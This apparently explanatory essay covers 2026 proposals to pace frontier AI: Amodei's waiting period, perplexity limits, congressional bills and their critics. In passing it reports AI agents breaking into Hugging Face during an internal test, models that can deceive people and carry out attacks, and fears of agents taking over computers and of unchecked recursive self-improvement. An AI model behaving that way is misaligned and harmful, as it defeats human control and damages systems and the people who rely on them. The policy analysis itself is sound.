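Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went from supporting disclosure laws in 2025 to asking for a slowdown in 2026. In June 2026 he cited the Collingridge dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to explain why Anthropic hadn't pressed for strict rules in 2023 and 2024. The company thought AI might one day act dangerously by itself or help someone make a biological weapon, but didn't know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might therefore have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers.

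Amodei says Anthropic learned from its voluntary safety policy that when a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95 per cent of the work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute, so in 2025 Anthropic supported disclosure laws such as SB 53.

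By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. He proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside experts would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He said stricter measures might become necessary, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

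Three months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), asking companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also worried by the break-in at Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

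Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on these ideas. It would let the government block dangerous training and internal use as well as releases, and it would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

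### Did waiting work, or did action come late?

Amodei defends the light rules of 2025 as right for their time, and later events partly support him. His June proposal would have let the government block releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of an internal test. If Congress had enacted the proposal immediately, the law would have had a serious gap within weeks.

But disclosure laws, which were supposed to provide the evidence for stricter rules, provided little of the evidence that changed Amodei's mind. He was persuaded by his own company's model, an acceleration he could see from inside the industry, and a break-in that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report. Waiting is also useful only if legislators can act on what they learn. In June Amodei already thought governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI, and by early December Congress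 had passed no law on frontier models.

Some of what Amodei now wants never required detailed knowledge of the risks. Supervisors already work inside some banks, as he points out, and a legislature could have put evaluators inside AI companies in 2024 without knowing whether hacking or biology would become dangerous first. It was probably right to leave detailed safety requirements until later, but governments were late to build the institutions that would write and enforce them. Amodei's judgement also warrants some caution, because strict early rules would have applied to his company.

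### How a waiting period would work

Under the November proposal, a developer that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people understanding or intervening. The wait itself wouldn't stop the developer from selling the model.

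A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because researchers can keep working with the old one. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model with the old model's help, but only four with the new model's help. During the 60-day wait, it does a third of the work with the old model. The rest takes about 80 days with the new one, so the next model arrives about 20 days late. If the new model cut the whole job to two months, the delay would be about 40 days. The wait therefore causes a longer delay when the new model speeds up research more.

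Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are very uncertain and are based on the wait applying to every small improvement. If it applied only to "significantly" better models, a developer might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

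Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lifland calculates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay automated AI research by about two weeks, while the six-week delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. The Swedish writer Olle Häggström, who had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, compares the new promise to slowing to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

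None of these measures would slow AI development to the speed of lawmaking. A bill might take three years, and at the current rate of progress time horizons would double ten times in that period. For them to double only once, progress would have to slow to a tenth of that rate.

### How would a law measure speed?

The other proposals of 2026 would limit different things.

| Proposal | What it would limit or measure | Who would enforce it |
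|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Days before a new model may help build the next | A government agency |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Perplexity, along with other measurements | Not specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No limit yet; asks for tools to control the pace | Governments |
| SAFE AI Act draft | How fast capabilities grow | The federal government |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Whether a system has banned traits | The federal government |

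#### OpenAI and perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

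OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2, so a lower score is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

Perplexity can reveal changes that outsiders would otherwise miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's published figures to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. Perplexity also has an advantage over training compute because it reflects gains in training efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that such gains seem to be a large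 part of the recent acceleration.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity would have treated them the same. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. The EU's training-compute threshold has the same weakness, but companies adopting a perplexity limit would be choosing a measure they had already seen fail.

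Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to a letter that appears in ordinary text, so its perplexity is infinite and it looks useless. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then improve their models suddenly once the limit ended.

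Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would help if an independent body judged compliance. They expect that auditors would catch the worst cheating and that companies could then improve the standard. A later jump would justify rejecting the limit only if its harm outweighed the benefit of the delay. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better training methods.

#### The letter and the two bills

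In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is the easiest proposal to correct by Collingridge's tests, because governments could develop the tools and then decide not to use them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials would still have to choose a scale for measuring capabilities, and that choice could determine how fast they appear to grow. Between GPT-4o and o3, for example, capabilities grew substantially by one measure and hardly at all by another.

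The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar avoids this problem because it doesn't measure speed. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A list of traits can cover too much, and the libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that this one would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, is a priority for the next Congress.

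### Who would control the slowdown?

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. He objected, among other things, to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts at about a hundredth of the computation behind leading models. He said it could burden smaller developers and help richer ones. That is a good argument against this threshold, and legislators could answer it by choosing a higher one. The argument applies less well to the waiting period, which restricts whichever company has just built a much stronger model and gives weaker rivals time to catch up.

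*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would let companies slow down on their own and rely on product liability to discipline them. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that companies' incentives are not good enough for liability to work alone. Liability is also limited because a lawsuit can't undo a permanent loss.

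The political scientist Dave Karpf distrusts the plan for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He points out that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them. An evaluator without that backing, who works beside much better-paid Anthropic staff, may end up applying for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

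Karpf was writing about the September essay, in which Anthropic voluntarily gave evaluators access while calling on governments to make other companies do the same. The November outline would legally require every frontier company to give access, which answers part of his objection but doesn't by itself make the evaluators independent. A law could also have the government choose and pay the evaluators, and bar them for a few years from working for companies they had inspected.

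### Competition with China and delayed benefits

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

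Whether the American lead leaves enough time for precaution depends on how long safety work takes. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, far longer than the American lead, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. A two-month delay might fit within the American lead, but even Amodei's year or two might not if widely available models trail the frontier by only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate.

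Slowing AI could also delay its benefits. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose better AI would eventually save a million lives a year. A two-month delay would then mean about 170,000 more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of that catastrophe by more than about 0.17 percentage points.

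The harm from delay could be smaller. A waiting period lets hospitals use a new model immediately, so at first it delays only later models. New drugs also typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, according to Amodei, who fears that AI will produce more candidates than regulators can handle. If regulators are the bottleneck, finding more drugs two months later makes little difference. Amodei therefore wants drug approval to speed up while frontier AI slows down.

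### A slowdown law also has to pass

A law to slow AI has to get through the same institutions that were too slow to regulate it. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, long enough for time horizons to double five times. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, so the measures could start after the acceleration they were meant to control.

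Companies can start sooner, and Anthropic's 14-day wait may at least show how such a rule works in practice. But a company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

The best reply to this objection is that Congress would have to grant the power to slow AI only once. An agency could then use it within days, and each delay would give legislators more time to write other rules. But Congress would have to write the first law without that extra time, and the law would give officials a great deal of power over a whole industry, which is a reason to debate it carefully.

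### What is the extra time for?

Extra time eases the Collingridge dilemma only if people learn something in that time and can still act on it. Amodei thinks the proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and whether a change in training prevents it.

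But Amodei also wants the extra time for public debate, and people could have used a pause for that in 2023. Some other preparations don't require advanced models either. The introduction to Fist's *should we pace ai self improvement* suggests improving security around biological laboratories, for example.

Slower growth in capabilities helps most with the evidence dilemma, because it gives researchers longer to study each model before the next one arrives. It helps less with entrenchment, because banks and hospitals could keep adopting existing models and become more dependent on them while developers waited. Governments would need to use that time to hire people who can test models and to pass rules that would otherwise come too late. Organisations would need to make sure they could still work without AI.

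The proposals differ in how strongly they encourage anyone to do this. Amodei's waiting period would end after 60 to 90 days even if nobody had learned anything, unless the agency extended it. Kaplan explains that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a milestone. Under that rule, a company that wasted the time would have to keep waiting. But someone would have to define the milestone, and a company that judged its own progress would be tempted to decide that it had already reached the milestone.

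Past pauses have had mixed results. The biologists who paused their DNA-splicing experiments in the 1970s used the time to agree on safety rules. However, after the 1925 pause in leaded petrol sales, the government never did the follow-up research its committee had requested.
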